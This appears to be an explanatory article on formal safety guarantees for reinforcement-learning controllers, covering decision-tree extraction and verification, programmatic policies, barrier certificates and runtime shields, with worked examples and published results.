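# What verified guarantees on simplified controllers have delivered in safety-critical reinforcement learning

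## What does a guarantee on a controller consist of?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to act by trial and error. At each time step the agent observes the state of its environment (for a delivery drone, its own position and the positions of nearby buildings) and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward. The policy, or controller, is the rule that maps what the agent observes to the action it takes. Training adjusts the policy until the total reward over a run, or episode, is high on average. Today the policy is usually a neural network, and nobody can tell by reading its weights what it will do in an unfamiliar situation.

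The usual mathematical framework is the Markov decision process. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) defines it by a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function, and a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means the next state depends only on the present state and action. If the drone flies north in a south-west wind, the transition function might give a 95 per cent probability of reaching the cell to the north and a 5 per cent probability of reaching the cell to the north-east.

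Engineers want to use reinforcement learning policies to steer robots, drive cars and set drug doses, where a single failure can injure someone. Some researchers therefore try to prove, before a controller is used, that certain failures cannot happen. Proving anything about a large neural network is hard, so these proofs mostly rely on something simpler.

### Why a high average is not enough

A controller can keep its average number of unsafe events within a limit and still far exceed that limit in some episodes. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) gives a small example in which an episode's "cost" is its number of unsafe events. Out of 100 episodes, 90 have a cost of 0 and 10 have a cost of 100. The mean is 10, well below the limit of 25, but each of those 10 episodes reaches four times the limit. The paper also found this pattern in an experiment on a simulated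 navigation task. CPO, a training algorithm designed to keep average cost within a limit, had a mean cost of 19 against the limit of 25, but its worst tenth of episodes averaged 139.

The gap can be wide even for very strong policies. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. The opponent won more than 97 per cent of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although human amateurs could beat the opponent. It had learned to steer KataGo into a few kinds of position that KataGo misplayed. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested three defences, and all the defended programs remained vulnerable to the same family of attacks.

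Very low failure rates are hard to establish by testing. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, point out that showing a failure rate below ε by random testing takes at least 1/ε episodes. For a car that must crash less than once in 100 million miles, that means at least 100 million miles of test driving. Their simulated humanoid, after 300,000 episodes of training, fell over about once in 110,000 episodes. Someone who tested it for 10,000 episodes would most likely have seen no falls.

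König, Marton and colleagues (2026), in *VESPA*, give good evidence that a policy can be unsafe even when its reward punishes every failure. They studied cart-pole, a standard exercise in which a moving cart must keep a pole upright. The agent earns reward for every step until the pole falls or the cart leaves its track, so reward and safety coincide completely. They took six policies with near-maximal scores and could not prove any of them safe for 200 steps. For one of the six, they sampled 100 million starting states and found 12 that led to failure.

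A proof has to cover those 12 as well. *Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026) defines formal verification as any rigorous mathematical method that reasons logically about a system's behaviour and yields guarantees against stated properties. Such a method covers a whole set of starting states at once, including any bad ones that a tester would be unlikely to draw.

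### The four parts

A guarantee on a controller is a claim with four parts: a property, an environment model, a set of starting states and a horizon. König and colleagues write it in one line. With S₀ for the starting states, S_safe for the states that satisfy the property, and n for the horizon:

for every s₀ in S₀ and every t ≤ n, the state s_t lies in S_safe.

The state s_t depends on the environment model f, which gives the next state from the current state and action. Under a policy π, s_{t+1} = f(s_t, π(s_t)).

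A cart rolling towards a wall shows what each part of a guarantee does. Quesel, Mitsch and colleagues (2015) work through the same problem with a car and a stop sign in *How to Model and Prove Hybrid Systems with KeYmaera*, a tutorial for a theorem prover. The cart is at position p and the wall is at position W. At speed v, with brakes that slow it at rate B, the cart needs a distance of v²/(2B) to stop. The controller may speed up while p + v²/(2B) is less than W, and must brake otherwise. The guarantee is that a cart that starts with room to stop never passes the wall's position, however long it runs.

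If the brakes slow the cart by 1 metre per second every second, a cart moving at 2 metres per second needs 2 metres to stop. A proof that is correct for this model doesn't apply to a wet floor where the brakes slow the cart by only 0.7 metres per second every second. The controller still starts braking 2 metres from the wall, but the cart needs nearly 2.9 metres, so it hits the wall. Reaction time is also part of the model. The simplest version assumes that the controller brakes exactly when the remaining distance equals the stopping distance, but a real controller checks its sensors at intervals, such as every 50 milliseconds. On the dry floor, a cart that begins braking 0.3 seconds late has 1.4 metres left and needs 2. Quesel and colleagues treat the two versions as separate models with separate proofs, and note that the version with instant reaction is often easier to prove.

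The guarantee depends just as much on the starting states. A cart that starts 2.5 metres from the wall at 2.5 metres per second needs 3.1 metres to stop, so it hits the wall even if it brakes immediately. The guarantee also depends on the property. If the cart had to stay at least 20 centimetres from the wall, the same controller would fail, because it can stop with its bumper touching the wall.

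The horizon, the length of time a guarantee covers, is the easiest part to overlook. A cart with no brakes, 2.5 metres from an obstacle and moving towards it at 2 metres per second, will not hit it for 1.25 seconds, so the cart counts as "safe for one second". The six cart-pole policies were all proved safe over 10 steps, which is a fifth of a second at that task's standard step length, but König and colleagues then found actual failures before step 200 in two of them.

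Many published guarantees cover only a single decision, with no time horizon. Marzari and colleagues give the example of a robot with an obstacle straight ahead, where the verifier checks that no sensor reading within a given error margin makes the policy output "forward". This check requires no environment model, and the tools for it are the most mature in the field. But the guarantee is much weaker, because a policy can pass the check at every step and still collide as small errors compound over a long run.

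### Safety, liveness and chance

"The cart never passes the wall" is a safety property, which requires that something bad never happens. Alpern and Schneider (1985) made this idea exact in *Defining Liveness*. Any run that violates a safety property does so at an identifiable point, after which nothing can repair the violation. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, such as the cart reaching its loading bay. No finite run can refute it, since the cart might still get there. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the combination of a safety property and a liveness property.

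A safety proof alone is no evidence that a controller is useful, because a cart that never moves also satisfies the safety property. A common solution is to set a deadline. "Reach the bay within 30 seconds" is a safety property because any run that violates it does so at a definite moment. König and colleagues do this for a car that has to rock its way out of a valley, requiring it to reach the hilltop within 200 steps.

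So far a single bad run has been enough to break the guarantee. Such a guarantee is absolute. To obtain one in an uncertain world, the modeller drops the probabilities and treats the wind, or the other drone, as an opponent that always makes the worst possible move. A probabilistic guarantee keeps the probabilities and bounds the risk: from these starting states, the chance of a violation within h steps is at most, say, 3 per cent. The horizon is indispensable here. A risk of 0.1 per cent per step sounds small, but over 1,000 steps it adds up to 63 per cent, and over an unlimited run failure becomes certain. (Some methods that also go by the name "probabilistic" sample runs instead, and their bound holds only with a stated level of confidence.)

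Researchers disagree about whether the weaker, probabilistic kind of guarantee is good enough. König and colleagues argue that no probabilistic guarantee suffices for safety-critical use. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a review article, argues instead that absolute guarantees may be unrealistic. For example, a drone cannot rule out a collision with another aircraft that flies erratically enough. The review seems right about that case, because if the other aircraft can do anything, the drone may have no safe action. But a probabilistic guarantee adds a source of error, since each probability in the model may be wrong. Even an absolute guarantee holds only within the model, as the wet floor example showed.

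### How a proof covers runs that nobody has tried

The cart can take infinitely many paths to the wall, and a proof has to cover all of them. The neatest way to do this is to find an invariant, a set of states that the system never leaves once it enters. For the cart, this is the set of states where p + v²/(2B) ≤ W, which means the cart still has room to stop.

Quesel and colleagues reduce the proof to three checks. First, the cart must start inside the set, which the starting condition ensures. Second, every state in the set must satisfy the property. This holds because the stopping distance is never negative, so p cannot exceed W. Third, no move may lead out of the set. While the cart brakes, its position advances at rate v and its stopping distance shrinks at the same rate, so their sum stays constant. While it speeds up, the sum grows, but the rule allows that only while there is room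 to spare, and in the model the controller always gets a turn before the room runs out. A cycle of control and motion that begins inside the set therefore ends inside it, so the property holds for any number of cycles.

But finding the invariant can be difficult for a policy with dozens of thresholds. The alternative is to compute which states the system can reach. A verifier takes the set S₀ of starting states and applies the policy and the model to get S₁, the set of all states possible after one step. It repeats this up to the horizon, then checks whether any of these reachable sets contains an unsafe state. *Verse* (2026), which describes a verification tool for scenarios with several agents, poses the problem in the same form.

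Exact reachable sets have awkward shapes, so verifiers enclose them in simpler ones. The simplest is a box, such as all positions between 0 and 0.5 metres combined with all speeds between 1 and 2 metres per second. The enclosing shape, called an over-approximation, contains every state the system can reach, plus some that it cannot. Suppose that the carts nearest the wall are always the slowest. A box includes every combination of position and speed within its ranges, so it also contains an imaginary cart that is both nearest and fastest. If the whole box stays clear of the wall, then every real cart does too, so the verdict "safe" is a proof. If the box touches the wall, the verdict "unsafe" may be a false alarm, because the only carts that hit the wall might be imaginary ones. A state or run that a verifier reports as unsafe is called a counterexample.

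The rate of false alarms depends on the system and the horizon. In cart-pole, König and colleagues measured a typical excess of at most 0.02 per cent of the box's width per step, which accumulates over many steps. For the car in the valley, they found that 98.6 per cent of the starting regions the verifier had failed to clear contained a real failure.

### Three designs

In the most direct design, an engineer trains a neural network, trains a decision tree (nested threshold tests that end in an action) or a short program to imitate it, and deploys only the imitation. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) did this with trees for cart-pole and for a version of the video game Pong, and the trees performed as well as the networks they imitated.

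With a shield, the network still selects actions, but the shield checks each one against a model of the environment and blocks or replaces any that might make a violation unavoidable. The network can be arbitrarily large and opaque because the proof is about the shield.

With a backup controller, the learned policy controls the system and a simple, trusted controller takes over when needed. The switch has to happen while the backup can still keep the system safe. For the cart, the backup is full braking, and the switch happens when p + v²/(2B) reaches W. This method is not sharply distinct from a shield, since a shield that replaces a bad action with "brake" does much the same thing.

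"Simplified" therefore has more than one meaning. A tree is a simpler policy, while a shield typically relies on a simpler model that keeps only what matters for safety. For the delivery drone, the review of shields suggests that the modeller can leave out the temperature and even the destination. In Pong, Bastani and colleagues simplified both the policy, by using a tree, and its input, by using a symbolic description of the game.

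Simplifying the policy and simplifying the model of the environment carry different risks. When an engineer simplifies the policy and deploys the simple version, the proof covers the policy that actually runs, and any loss shows up as worse performance, which people can measure. A proof based on a simplified model may not hold in the real environment, where the agent acts. If the model wrongly marks a state as harmless, the shield will let the agent enter it. Experiments are needed to check whether a model is close enough to the world, and these are scarce. Newcomb and Ochoa reviewed 46 studies published between 2020 and mid-2025, and count limited real-world validation among the field's persistent gaps.

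## How is a decision tree controller extracted and proved safe?

In a decision tree controller, each internal node holds one threshold test, such as whether the pole leans by more than one degree, and each leaf holds an action. Each leaf therefore covers a box-shaped region of states where the action never changes, which makes trees convenient to verify.

A good decision tree is hard to train directly. Neural networks learn through many tiny adjustments to their weights, but a tiny adjustment to a threshold in a tree usually changes no action, so the same training does not work. Bastani and colleagues tried an older method that keeps refitting a tree during reinforcement learning. After 200,000 episodes of cart-pole, the tree scored 104 out of 200. Their own method, VIPER, trains a network first and then copies it into a tree.

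### Copying a network into a tree

VIPER needs two things from the trained network: the action that it takes in any given state, and its Q-function. Q(s, a) is the total reward to expect if the agent takes action a in state s and follows the network from then on. V(s) is the total to expect if the agent follows the network straight away. The method then runs in a loop:

1. Run the current controller for a few episodes and record the states it passes through. In the first round this controller is the network, and in every later round it is the newest tree.
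2. Label each recorded state with the network's action there, and add it to the data from earlier rounds.
3. Draw a training sample from all the data, with each state's chance of selection proportional to V(s) − min Q(s, a), where the minimum is over the available actions.
4. Fit a new tree to the sample with CART, a standard tree-fitting algorithm, and return to step 1.

After the last round (the 80th, in the case of Atari Pong) VIPER keeps the tree that performed best.

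Step 1 runs the tree because the tree makes mistakes that the network does not. One bad push on cart-pole can leave the pole leaning in a way that never occurs in the network's own episodes, and a tree trained only on those episodes has no data on how to recover. VIPER takes this idea from DAgger, an earlier imitation-learning algorithm.

The weighting in step 3 is new. Suppose the agent earns one point per step and 150 steps remain. When the pole is upright and still, a push in either direction is harmless because the network can correct it a moment later. V is 150 and the worst Q is about 150, so the weight is close to zero. When the pole is about to tip over, the right push still leads to 150 points but the wrong one leads to perhaps 3, so the weight is about 147. Bastani and colleagues call such states critical. CART puts its splits where the sample has most to separate, so the tree uses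 its leaves mainly for states where a mistake loses many points, and uses few to copy the network's choices where any choice would do.

A small example in the paper shows that choosing a controller by counting its disagreements with the network can go badly wrong. A corridor has a prize down a side turning near its left end and a slightly smaller prize at its right end. The network goes left and takes the turning. An algorithm that counts disagreements would choose a controller that always goes left over one that always goes right, because the first disagrees with the network only at the turning and the second disagrees almost everywhere. But the controller that always goes left collects nothing, while the other collects the smaller prize.

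Bastani and colleagues prove that the reward a tree loses relative to the network equals the expected sum of V(s) − Q(s, a) over the states in the tree's own episodes, where a is the action the tree took. VIPER weights each state by the same difference, but with the worst action in place of the tree's action. This weight is an upper limit on the loss in that state, and the algorithm can compute it before the tree exists.

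"Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction" also proves a bound on the reward lost by an idealised version of the algorithm. The bound doesn't strictly cover VIPER, because the proof needs a convex loss function (one where any local minimum is also a global minimum), and the loss for decision trees isn't convex. The bound is also on average reward, so safety requires a separate proof about the finished tree.

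The weighting reduced the computation needed for that proof by producing smaller trees. For a perfect score of 21 on Atari Pong, VIPER needed a tree with 769 nodes, while DAgger needed 7,967. For a score of 20, the sizes were 127 and 3,459. But this advantage may only hold for larger trees. Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, found that a simpler form of imitation did about as well as VIPER when the trees had to be small enough to read.

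### Four proofs about VIPER trees

To verify a tree, Bastani and colleagues combine it with the environment model in one logical formula. Each leaf contributes a clause of the form "if the state lies in this region, the next state is this linear function of the current one." The formula repeats these clauses for every time step and adds the condition that the controller violates the safety requirement. They then use the solver Z3 to search for values that make the formula true. Any such values describe a counterexample, and if Z3 proves that none exist, the controller is safe in the model.

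**Toy Pong.** Nobody had equations for Atari Pong, so the proof concerns a simpler game. A ball bounces without friction around a court 30 units wide and 20 high, and the player moves a paddle along the bottom. Bastani and colleagues wanted to prove that the paddle never misses, however long the game lasts. Z3 can only handle a finite number of steps, so they proved that a ball that starts in the upper half of the court is back in the upper half within 40 steps. The vertical speed is at least 1, so a trip down and up takes at most 40. The same argument applies again after each return, so the proof covers a game of any length.

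The 31-node tree had a perfect average score over 50 games, but Z3 found a start from which it could lose. With the ball near the edge of the screen, the paddle oscillated and could miss. Bastani and colleagues found two repairs. One adds a node at the top of the tree that takes a safer action in that region, and the other makes the paddle one unit longer. With either repair, Z3 proved in just under five seconds that the controller never loses.

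The original network did not lose from that start, so the copying had introduced the fault. Nobody could tell whether the network had faults of its own. The example is a good argument for verifying a tree rather than trusting it because its teacher was good.

For cart-pole, the goal was to prove that the pole never falls. The proof covers only ten steps of a 200-step episode, starting with the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and angular speed all within 0.05 of zero. It also replaces the true equations of motion with a linear approximation, which is accurate while the pole is nearly upright. Z3 completed the proof in 1.5 seconds. Vasic, Petrovic and colleagues (2019) kept both simplifications in *MoËT* when they verified a related kind of controller.

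A stable controller brings the system back to its balance point. The reward was only for keeping the pole off the ground, and neither the network nor the tree extracted from it was stable. Bastani and colleagues therefore replaced the network as the teacher with a classical controller computed from the equations of motion. From this controller they extracted a tree with one test and two leaves, where each leaf holds a linear formula for the force.

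The proof relies on a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that is zero at the balance point, positive everywhere else, and always decreasing as the system moves. Because this quantity keeps falling, the system ends up at the balance point. An optimiser found a suitable function in 3.9 seconds, and it covers all starts within 0.03 of balance in each of the four quantities. The equations of motion were again approximate, this time a fifth-degree polynomial. The controller uses only one leaf this close to balance, so the proof is about a single linear formula and hardly involves the rest of the tree.

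The fourth check, **robustness**, measures how far the inputs can shift before the action changes. Bastani and colleagues ran it on the 769-node Atari Pong tree at five randomly chosen states, and each took under three seconds. They ran the same check on a neural network trained on the same game, using Reluplex, then a leading verifier for neural networks. Reluplex took between 12 and 649 seconds at four of the states and timed out after an hour at the fifth. Network verifiers have since become much faster. The check was possible for Atari Pong because it needs no model of the game, but it covers only single decisions.

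### Following a set of states through a tree

Checking the whole run with one formula takes much more computation as the horizon grows, and the alternative is to compute the reachable set in stages. *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) compares the two approaches for neural controllers and notes that working in stages is often more tractable but lets errors build up from one stage to the next.

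Trees suit this method well, as a toy system shows. The state is a single number x. The controller applies action a = +1 if x is at most 0, and a = −1 otherwise, and the next state is x + 0.5a. The system starts anywhere between −0.2 and 0.3. That range straddles the threshold, so the verifier cuts it there and moves each piece separately:

| Step | States before | Action | States after |
|---|---|---|---|
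| 1 | −0.2 to 0 | +1 | 0.3 to 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 to 0.3 | −1 | −0.5 to −0.2 |
| 2 | 0.3 to 0.5 | −1 | −0.2 to 0 |
| 2 | −0.5 to −0.2 | +1 | 0 to 0.3 |

After two steps the pieces fit back together into the starting range. From here on nothing new can happen, so these four rows cover runs of any length, and x never goes beyond 0.5 in either direction. Verifiers call this a fixpoint: the set of states found so far has stopped growing, which makes it an invariant. (This controller is safe but not stable, since it jumps back and forth for ever.)

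The verifier keeps the pieces separate to avoid false alarms. In the toy system, a single box around both pieces after step 1 would run from −0.5 to 0.5. It would include 0, although the system cannot be near 0 at that step, so the verifier would raise a false alarm if 0 were unsafe. However, every piece that straddles a threshold splits again, so the number of pieces can grow very quickly when there are many thresholds and steps. The toy system avoids this growth because neither piece straddles the threshold at step 2.

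*Safety Verification of Decision-Tree Policies in Continuous Time* (Schilling, Lukina and colleagues, 2023) applied this procedure to real equations of motion. Its cart-pole tree has five nodes. The verifier reached a fixpoint in under a minute, so the proof that the pole stays within a narrow band around vertical holds for all time, which is a much stronger result than a proof for ten steps. In a preliminary attempt, the same team failed to verify a cart-pole task in which the controller has to swing the pole up from hanging down.

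The VIPER proofs cover the system only at the instants when the controller acts. A drone might be inside a corridor at each of those instants and still cut a corner in between. Schilling and colleagues also close this gap by computing an enclosure of every state the system can reach during each interval between actions, as well as at its end.

They also observed that the number of nodes is a poor guide to how hard a tree is to verify, because some leaves share an action and others are never used. In their experience, the difficulty depended most on how often the reachable set lay partly on each side of a threshold. A large tree that rarely splits the set can be easier to verify than a small one that splits it at every step.

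### Turning failed proofs into training data

The ten-step cart-pole proof is weak evidence that a controller will stay safe for longer. König and colleagues could not prove six high-scoring controllers safe for 200 steps, though all six had passed the ten-step proof. For one of them, the longer proof reached only step 27. Three of the six were VIPER trees, chosen for their high scores from a batch of 21 with limits of between 2 and 128 leaves. Sampling found actual failures before step 200 in 20 of those 21 trees. Among the six controllers, a higher score did not always mean a longer provably safe period.

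When a tree fails verification, VESPA, the method that König and colleagues propose, retrains it on the states that caused the failure. An engineer would normally train a new tree instead, without knowing whether it will pass. VESPA works with trees from SYMPOL, which Marton and colleagues developed to train trees directly rather than copy them from another controller. The tree always acts using hard thresholds, but SYMPOL replaces each threshold with a smooth curve when it computes how to adjust the tree, so that the training algorithm can measure the effect of small changes. The verifier therefore examines the same tree that earned the reward during training, and training can resume on it at any time.

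VESPA first computes reachable sets, as in the toy system but with four-dimensional boxes for cart-pole. A box that touches the unsafe region is a poor starting point for training, because the pole has already fallen by then. The verifier instead uses its record of the actions that led there to run the dynamics backwards for ten steps, and finds a region from which the current tree is heading towards failure but may still have time to recover. Half of the new training episodes start in such regions, and the rest start in the usual places so that the tree keeps performing well where it already does. After 100,000 training steps, the verifier checks the new tree, and on cart-pole VESPA keeps it only if the proof reaches at least as far as before.

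To test whether the counterexamples help, König and colleagues also ran the loop without them. This version still verified each new tree and discarded the worse ones, but all its training episodes began from ordinary starting states.

On cart-pole, over 48 runs of each method, proofs initially covered 63.8 steps on average. VESPA raised this to 85.1 after two rounds of retraining and to at least 92.7 by the end. The comparison method took ten rounds to reach about 85 and did not improve further. Using counterexamples therefore lengthened the proofs much faster, though plain retraining with a verifier checking the results achieved most of the gain.

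Making the trees safe lowered their performance. The mean score fell from 496 to 423 out of 500 with VESPA, and to 477 without the counterexamples. The median with VESPA was still 492, so a minority of trees with much lower scores must account for most of the drop. König and colleagues suspect that the scores fell because training episodes ended at step 200, while the score counts 500 steps. If they are right, longer training episodes could prevent the loss.

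No cart-pole tree was proved safe for all 200 steps. In 40 of the 48 VESPA runs, the verifier ran out of memory on a data-centre graphics processor before reaching a result. The figure of 92.7 is therefore a lower bound, and some of these trees may be safe for much longer. Cart-pole controllers switch between left and right very often, so the thresholds keep splitting the reachable set into more pieces, which fits what Schilling and colleagues observed about thresholds.

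Schilling and colleagues' proof covers unlimited time rather than 92.7 steps, but it applies to a single five-node tree and a claim about the pole's angle. König and colleagues also required the cart to stay on its track, and they tested trees with up to seven levels of thresholds.

The results were better on mountain car, a task in which a car must rock its way out of a valley and the state is only the car's position and speed. König and colleagues divided the starting positions into 16,384 small intervals and verified each one separately. At first, they could prove for an average of 55.7 per cent of the intervals that the car reaches the hilltop within 200 steps. After at most five rounds of VESPA, 53 of 60 runs ended with a tree proved to succeed from every interval, and the mean score rose from 84 to 92. The proofs for those 53 trees cover every starting state in the benchmark, where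 the car always starts at rest.

The loop also did well here without counterexamples, with 46 of 60 runs fully proved. In practice, verifying after every round of training may matter as much as where the training episodes begin.

### Trees that are easier to verify

VIPER's Pong tree has hundreds of nodes. Marton and colleagues report that SYMPOL's trees average about 50 nodes, compared with 292 for copied trees with eight levels. On cart-pole, SYMPOL's trees match a neural network's perfect score. On lunar lander, where a spacecraft has to touch down gently, the network scored 241, SYMPOL −57 and the copied trees −150. Training the tree directly clearly works better than copying at these sizes, but a controller that scores −57 has not learned to land and would not be useful even if it were proved safe.

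A tree of 50 nodes is also small enough to read, which can reveal flaws that a verifier would miss. Marton and colleagues trained a tree to cross a room with patches of lava and reach a goal that was always in the same corner. It succeeded every time, but when they inspected it, they saw that it had learned to follow the wall and avoid lava, without reference to the goal. It got stuck when they moved the goal or the lava. A proof about the original room would still have succeeded. They retrained the tree on rooms with random layouts, and the new tree headed for the goal.

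Allowing slanted boundaries can also shrink a tree. An ordinary tree tests one quantity at a time, so it can only approximate a diagonal boundary with a staircase. In a 10 by 10 grid whose best policy changes along the diagonal, VIPER needed 21 nodes, while a method by Vasic and colleagues needed three. Their method first picks a region using a weighted sum of the inputs, then applies a small tree. Their cart-pole controller adds up the four measurements with fixed weights, pushes right if the total exceeds −1, and otherwise pushes left. Verification for ten steps took between 5.5 and 336 seconds, depending mostly on the number of regions. However, slanted boundaries do not cut a box into smaller boxes, so a verifier like VESPA's would have to over-approximate every cut.

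Pruning removes branches from a finished tree, which can make it more readable and seems likely to help the verifier. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) remove the nodes that the controller visits least and keep the change if the average reward holds up. This looks risky for safety because a rarely visited node may be the one that handles a rare emergency. König and colleagues have shown that average reward reveals little about such cases, so a pruned tree needs a new proof.

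Harder tasks need larger trees. Bastani and colleagues copied a controller for half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, with little loss of reward (4,014 against the network's 4,189), but the tree had 9,757 nodes and they did not try to verify it. Ringer and Tokic started from a much stronger network, which scored 8,898, and limited the tree to 1,024 leaves, which reduced the score to 5,023. On a simulated walking robot, their tree kept less than half of the network's reward.

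*In Search of Trees* (2024) describes a method that doesn't need a teacher. It searches all the trees that use a fixed set of thresholds and returns a small tree that provably reaches the goal in the fewest steps from the given starting states. The method needs only a deterministic simulator, with no equations. But a simulator can only run from one starting state at a time, so the guarantee, unlike one from a reachable set, doesn't extend to a continuous range of starting states.

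### Why the tree has to be the controller

Because trees lose performance on hard tasks, one option is to verify the tree but deploy the network. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (Farooq and Iqbal, 2026) examines this option for teams of simulated drones that exchange messages while they search a grid for targets. Each drone's tree has about 1,800 internal nodes and chooses the same action as its network 97.9 per cent of the time. For a team of five, the analysis of the trees gave a collision probability of 0.3 per cent over 200 steps.

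A bound for the networks has to allow for their disagreements with the trees. If every disagreement causes a collision, which is the worst case, the networks' collision probability is at most the trees' probability plus the number of steps times the rate of disagreement, or 0.003 + 200 × 0.021, which is about 4.2. A probability can't exceed 1, so this bound is uninformative. Even 99.9 per cent agreement would give a bound of about 20 per cent.

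Farooq and Iqbal acknowledge this and rely on simulation instead. Drones controlled by the networks collided in 0.2 per cent of 10,000 episodes, close to the figure for the trees. Only 7 per cent of the disagreements occurred when another drone was close enough to risk a collision, which explains why the worst case did not occur. These results are reassuring about average behaviour, but this kind of evidence can easily miss rare failures, such as the 12 bad starts in 100 million on cart-pole.

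## What do controllers written as short programs add?

An ordinary decision tree can only compare the current readings with thresholds. A short program can also do arithmetic on them and use earlier readings, so one line can express a rule that a tree could only approximate with many leaves. But a good program is harder to find, because there are infinitely many to search and a small edit to one can change its behaviour completely.

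### Finding a program with a neural teacher

In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Verma, Murali and colleagues searched for programs that drive a car in the racing simulator TORCS. They first limited the search with a grammar, called a sketch, that allowed if-then-else rules for switching between PID controllers. A PID controller is a standard industrial formula that sets its output from how far a reading is from its target, the sum of recent errors, and how fast the reading is changing. The search had to find the switching conditions and the numerical parameters.

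The NDPS algorithm learns from a neural network much as VIPER does. In each round, it runs the current program for a lap and records what the network would have done at each point. VIPER then fits a new tree from scratch, but NDPS tries programs with a similar structure to the current one, tunes their numbers to match the network's recorded actions, and keeps the closest match. From a pool of programs that imitate the network, the search starts with the one that earns the highest reward in a race, and it ends when the reward stops improving.

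For a track called Aalborg, the search produced this program for the accelerator, rewritten here in plain notation:

```
if the car is within 0.001 of the centre line:
    target = 0.44
else:
    target = 0.40
acceleration = 3.97 × (target − rpm)
             + 0.01 × (sum of the last five values of target − rpm)
             + 48.79 × (previous rpm − rpm)
```

Here "rpm" is the engine speed, scaled between 0 and 1. The program uses only two of the 29 sensors, and anyone who knows PID control can follow it.

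The programs were slower than the network, taking 61.6 seconds a lap against 54.3 on the easier of two tracks and 159 against 110 on Aalborg. The teacher was clearly necessary. Without it, the search found a program that took 127 seconds on the easier track, and after twelve hours it had found none that could finish a race on Aalborg. On four tracks not used in training, the programs finished every race, while the networks crashed in every one. The programs' lower speed and gentler steering may explain part of that difference.

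Verma and colleagues proved that their programs' commands change smoothly and stay within bounds. If the engine speed has changed by less than 0.006 in total over the last few readings, the acceleration command changes by less than 0.49 from one step to the next. This limit can be checked by hand, since a switch of target contributes about 0.16, the last term at most 0.29, and everything else less than 0.03. They proved a similar limit of 0.11 for a steering program. They also proved bounds on the commands themselves, such as an acceleration between −54.53 and 53.03 for all sensor readings in the normal range. This bound has no practical value in TORCS, which already cuts off extreme commands.

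Neither proof involves the road, so a car can satisfy both properties and still drive into a wall. The only evidence that these programs avoid crashes is the laps they completed.

### Proving that a program stays safe

Zhu, Magill and colleagues (2019), in *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, use the equations of motion to prove that a controller stays safe for an unlimited time. One of their basic programs keeps a pendulum upright by applying a force of −12.05 times the angle minus 5.87 times the angular speed. The search adjusts these two weights at random and moves towards values that make the program's actions match a trained network's, with a large penalty for reaching an unsafe state.

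The proof needs an invariant. A solver looks for a polynomial E, which control theorists call a barrier certificate, that meets three conditions:

- E(s) > 0 for every unsafe state s.
- E(s) ≤ 0 for every starting state s.
- E(s′) ≤ E(s) whenever the program takes the system from s to s′ in one step.

E is positive in every unsafe state. It starts at or below zero and never rises, so the system can never reach an unsafe state. The invariant is the set of states where E(s) ≤ 0.

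Suppose the state is a single number x, the next state is x + a, and the program sets a = −0.5x, so each step halves x. The system starts with x between −1 and 1, and a state is unsafe if x is at least 2 or at most −2. E = x² − 1 meets all three conditions. It is at least 3 in every unsafe state and at most 0 in every starting state, and it never rises because each step cuts x² to a quarter. If the program set a = 0.5x instead, x would grow by half at every step, so E would rise and the third condition would fail.

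When the solver finds no suitable E, the program may still be safe, because a more complicated polynomial might work. Zhu and colleagues respond by shrinking the set of starting states around a sample point until a proof succeeds. Then they look for a starting state that the invariant doesn't cover and build another program for it. They call this state a counterexample, although it only lacks a proof so far and may not lead to failure.

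One example is an oscillator with position x and speed y, which must both stay between −5 and 5. The first program, 0.39x − 1.41y, had an invariant that left out the starting state x = 2.249, y = 2. A second program, 0.88x − 2.34y, had an invariant that covered the remaining starting states. The finished controller is an if-then-else program that checks which invariant contains the current state and applies the matching formula. The procedure is not guaranteed to finish, but it did on all 15 benchmarks, which had between 2 and 18 variables.

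For cart-pole, the result was a program with four cases and a proof that covers any number of steps, whereas the proofs for König and colleagues' trees all covered fewer than 200. The two tasks differ in their limits and starting states, but the kind of controller probably matters too, because the program's force varies smoothly within each case.

### Running the program beside the network

As with trees, a proof about a program doesn't cover the network the program imitates. Zhu and colleagues solve this by deploying the network with the program and its invariant as a shield. At each step, the shield predicts the state that the network's action would lead to. If that state is in the invariant, the shield allows the action, and otherwise it uses the program's action instead.

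In the toy system, suppose that x is 0.9 and the network proposes a = 0.4. That would take x to 1.3, where E is positive, so the shield applies the program's action of −0.45 instead. The state 1.3 is not unsafe, and the network might have recovered from it, so a shield of this kind can be stricter than necessary. (Other shields find their safe set by solving a game against the environment.)

The team simulated each benchmark 1,000 times for 5,000 steps. In seven of the 15, the network never failed and the shield never intervened. In the other eight, the network alone failed 805 times, and the shield prevented every failure. The results for five of those eight show how much the cost varied:

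| Benchmark | Failures of the network alone | Interventions in 5 million steps | Extra running time | Steps to settle: shielded network | Steps to settle: program alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | 182 | 185 | 6.4% | 7.2 | 9.8 |
| Pendulum | 60 | 65 | 9.7% | 44.2 | 58.6 |
| Cart-pole | 47 | 1,799 | 5.6% | 681 | 1,913 |
| Platoon of eight cars | 40 | 1,080 | 6.1% | 38.5 | 55.4 |
| Oscillator with filter | 371 | 93,703 | 21.3% | 694 | 1,135 |

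The oscillator had the highest intervention rate, at only 1.9 per cent, and about three-quarters of those interventions stopped a decision that was actually unsafe. The last two columns show the best reason for keeping the network. The program alone was slower to settle on every benchmark and took almost three times as long on cart-pole.

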